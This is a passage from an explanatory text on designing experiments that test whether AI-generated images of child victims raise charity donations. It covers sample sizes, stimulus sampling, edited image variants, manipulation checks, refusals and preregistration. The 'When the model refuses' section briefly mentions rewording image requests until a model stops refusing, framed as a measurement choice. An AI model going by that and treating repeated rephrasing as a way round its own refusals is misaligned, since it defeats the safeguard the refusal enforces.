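The last question in the table of comparisons needs a much larger sample because it concerns an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. Suppose the AI victim adds 7 pp to the story and 2 pp to the statistics, an interaction of 5 pp. Four averages contribute uncertainty to this estimate instead of two, so each of the four groups needs twice as many people as before, or about 2,010. The two-by-two part of the design alone needs about 8,040 people.

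Interactions also tend to be smaller than the effects they modify. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect then has only 10% power for the interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction are more than three times too large on average. Detecting a 2.5-point interaction in the flood appeal would take about 32,000 people. Researchers who can't recruit that many should design the test to measure the main effect of the pictures and report the interaction as uncertain.

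The formula also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether people donate after receiving a letter. In that case, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the average share of people who donate across the two groups. If 2% of people respond to a plain letter, detecting a rise to 2.5% takes about 13,800 letters per group. A large charity could send that many, and its donors would be spending their own money. Testing with a small online bonus costs less and still involves real money.

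### One picture is not enough

These numbers account only for variation between people, not between images. If the researchers use one AI picture and one photograph, and the AI picture raises more money, they have learned only that this AI picture beat this photograph. The difference may be due to an incidental detail, such as the child squinting in the photograph.

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that an experiment like this effectively has a sample of one, however many people take part. They describe studies in which mock jurors judged the testimony of a child or an adult. Some studies found children less credible than adults, some found them more credible, and some found no difference. These studies mostly compared one child with one adult. Wells and two other colleagues then tested 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds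 and 14 adults as witnesses. Credibility varied so much within each age group that a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

Using many examples of each kind is known as stimulus sampling. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the statistical case for it in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for many designs. If each person sees one picture, the standard error of the difference between AI pictures and photographs is approximately:

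standard error = √(2σ²/n + 2τ²/q)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects among pictures of the same kind, and q is the number of pictures of each kind. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term. The table shows the standard error in percentage points, assuming τ = 3 pp.

| Pictures of each kind | 1,005 people per group | 10,000 people per group | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
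| 1 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With one picture of each kind, an error of 4.2 points remains no matter how many people take part. With 50 of each, that error falls to 0.6 points. To detect a 5-point difference with 80% power, the researchers would need about 1,130 people per group if they used 50 pictures of each kind, and at least 2,300 per group if they used 10. If they used only 5 of each, they couldn't reach 80% power with any number of people.

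Ignoring the variation between pictures leads to false discoveries. Suppose AI pictures and photographs work equally well on average, and the researchers test one of each with 1,005 people per group. An ordinary analysis would show a false difference between the two kinds about 45% of the time, instead of 5%. With 10,000 people per group, it would do so about 80% of the time, because the larger sample would measure the irrelevant difference between the two individual pictures more precisely. Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model, which treats both the people and the pictures as samples.

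They also show that giving every participant different pictures always provides more statistical power than reusing the same few. A model could easily generate 1,005 pictures of crying children, but finding as many comparable photographs would be hard, and someone would have to check every picture. Fifty of each seems a reasonable compromise.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the emphasis on large numbers of examples. He and two colleagues argue that five to ten carefully chosen examples are often more than enough, because researchers' main concern should be whether the examples work for the proposed reason. He reanalysed an experiment with 20 pairs of stories about revealing someone's secret. On average, people were more willing to reveal intentional misdeeds than unintentional ones, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair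 about a man who had cut himself, in one version on purpose, and people may have revealed that secret to get him help.

The right number of pictures depends on the question. A researcher could learn a lot about why a picture of a crying child raises money from eight well-matched pairs. A claim about the general effect of a model's pictures needs many more, chosen by a rule rather than by the researchers' taste. In both cases, Simonsohn's advice to plot the result for each picture is sound, because a single picture could account for the whole average effect.

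### Controlled variants

An image model can edit a photograph of a calm child to show the same child crying, which used to take skilled editing or another session with an actor. Each child can then appear in both the neutral and the distressed version, so differences in appeal between children cancel out. If the effect of crying varies between children with a standard deviation of 1 pp, the choice of pictures adds a standard error of about 0.14 pp with fifty pairs.

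But the edit may change more than the tears. The model might also darken the sky, make the child thinner or dirty the child's clothes. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, found a similar problem with text. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remove the profanity from social media comments while keeping the meaning, topic and style. About 6% of the new comments still contained profanity. Many of the new comments that were easiest to tell from the originals used the word "foolish", which hardly anyone writes on social media.

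To fix this, they generate far more versions than the experiment needs and convert each into a list of numbers that describes its content. An algorithm then selects two groups of versions that differ in the feature under test but match on average in everything else the numbers describe. For the flood appeal, it would tend to reject pairs in which the image with the sadder child also had a darker sky.

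Matching doesn't work for cases that have no counterpart. Ben-Michael and Branson couldn't isolate the effect of profanity in extremely hostile comments because no polite comment resembled them. The most harrowing pictures may likewise have no believable calm version, and an experiment that leaves them out can't measure their effect.

People still have to check the generated images. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which describes a platform for survey experiments, treats AI-generated images as acceptable if researchers decide what to vary beforehand, write the prompts carefully and review the output. For a flood appeal, reviewers who don't know the purpose of the test could list every difference they notice between the two versions of each picture.

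Ben-Michael and Branson also show how to use an AI model's predictions to make an estimate more precise without biasing it. This would help very little here, because a prediction based only on the picture can explain only differences between pictures, which make up less than 1% of the variation in gifts under the figures above.

### Did people see what the researchers intended?

A manipulation check tests whether an experiment changed what it was supposed to change. The term doesn't refer to manipulating people. Here the researchers need to confirm that the crying child looks sadder than the calm one and that the photograph looks about as sad as the AI victim.

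A separate group of participants should rate the pictures before the main experiment, because Moche and colleagues found that asking people about their feelings before they donate can raise donations. In the main experiment, researchers should ask about distress after the donation. They should also record whether the picture loaded and how long it stayed on the screen.

Suspicion that a picture is synthetic is harder to handle. Asking about it before the gift would put the idea in people's heads, so this question should also come afterwards. Excluding everyone who recognized the AI picture as synthetic can produce an apparent effect where there is none.

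Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are wary and give 20% of the bonus while the rest give 35%, whatever picture they see. Both groups average 32%. All 200 wary people in the AI group say the picture looked synthetic, but only 50 of the wary people in the photograph group do. Excluding everyone who said so raises the AI group's average to 35% and the photograph group's to 32.6%, so the AI picture appears to raise 2.4 points more. The main analysis should therefore include everyone. To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers can vary it by assigning labels at random, within the limits on deception that an ethics committee sets.

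### When the model refuses

Some image models will refuse to draw an injured or distressed child, so researchers have to decide in advance how to handle refusals. Rewording the request until the model complies measures how its pictures can affect people when the user is persistent, while counting a refusal as a result measures what an ordinary user would get.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests for pictures, and the 60 pictures it makes raise the donation rate by 5 percentage points compared with words alone. If a charity sends the letter without a picture whenever the model refuses, the average gain across all 100 requests is only 3 percentage points. A report should give both figures.

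Refusals can also spoil the comparison with photographs. A model is most likely to refuse the most harrowing scenes, so the pictures it makes will be milder than a full set of photographs. The researchers should compare AI pictures only with photographs of the same scenes. They should also publish the prompts, the number of attempts and the exact model version, because an updated version may refuse different requests.

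### Following people up

To see whether an effect lasts, researchers can invite participants back after a month and give them a new bonus to share. They need to recruit extra people at the start because some won't return. If 70% return, a study that needs 1,005 people per group at the follow-up has to start with about 1,436 per group. If the effect has faded from 5 percentage points to 2.5, about 4,020 people per group need to return.

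In the follow-up, researchers should also ask whether people regret their first gift or trust the charity less. A picture that raises 25 cents today may cost the charity more than that if donors ignore its next letter. Researchers should also compare how many people from each group return.

### Committing to a plan

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting any data. Eight versions of an appeal make 28 possible pairs. If all eight worked equally well, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.4 significant differences by chance. Without such a plan, a researcher could choose which pair to emphasise after seeing the results, and could often find something to report.

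The plan should therefore name the main comparison, the outcome, the sample size, and the rules for choosing pictures and excluding participants. If three comparisons matter equally, the researchers can divide the 5% significance level equally among them. This raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 20.9, and the number of people per group from 1,005 to about 1,340.

The plan should also state the smallest effect that would matter. For a charity, that might be a gain just large enough to cover the cost of the picture. For a regulator worried about manipulation, it might be much smaller, because a model can reach millions of people.

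### Reporting a null result

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that pictures have no effect. Suppose the AI victim raises 0.5 percentage points more than words alone. With 1,005 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to 4.0 points, ignoring the small uncertainty from a large set of pictures. The researchers can reasonably rule out an effect of 5 points but not one of 2. With 6,280 people per group, the interval would run from −0.9 to 1.9, and they could narrowly rule out 2 as well. A report should give the interval and compare it with the smallest effect that matters.

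The manipulation checks affect how to interpret a null result. If the picture of the crying child upset people no more than the picture of the calm one, the test provides little evidence about emotional pictures, because these weren't emotional enough. If the crying child made people feel much worse but they gave the same amount, the result is evidence that distress doesn't increase donations, at least in that setting.

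Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero. Simonsohn reanalysed an experiment in which people chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, Black candidates were chosen about equally often in expansive and constricted poses, at 22% and 23%. But one man's share fell from 47% to 13% when he adopted the expansive pose, and pose had a significant effect for about half the candidates when each was analysed individually. If some AI pictures raise donations and others lower them, a charity could test its pictures and keep only the successful ones, so the average effect would understate what AI can do for it. Anyone who selects a picture this way should test it again on new people, because the best result out of fifty will be partly due to luck.

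A second team should also use new pictures. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this because a result may depend on peculiarities of the original set, and adds that the new set often has to be larger. Researchers should publish the pictures and the individual gifts even if they find no effect, to avoid adding to publication bias.
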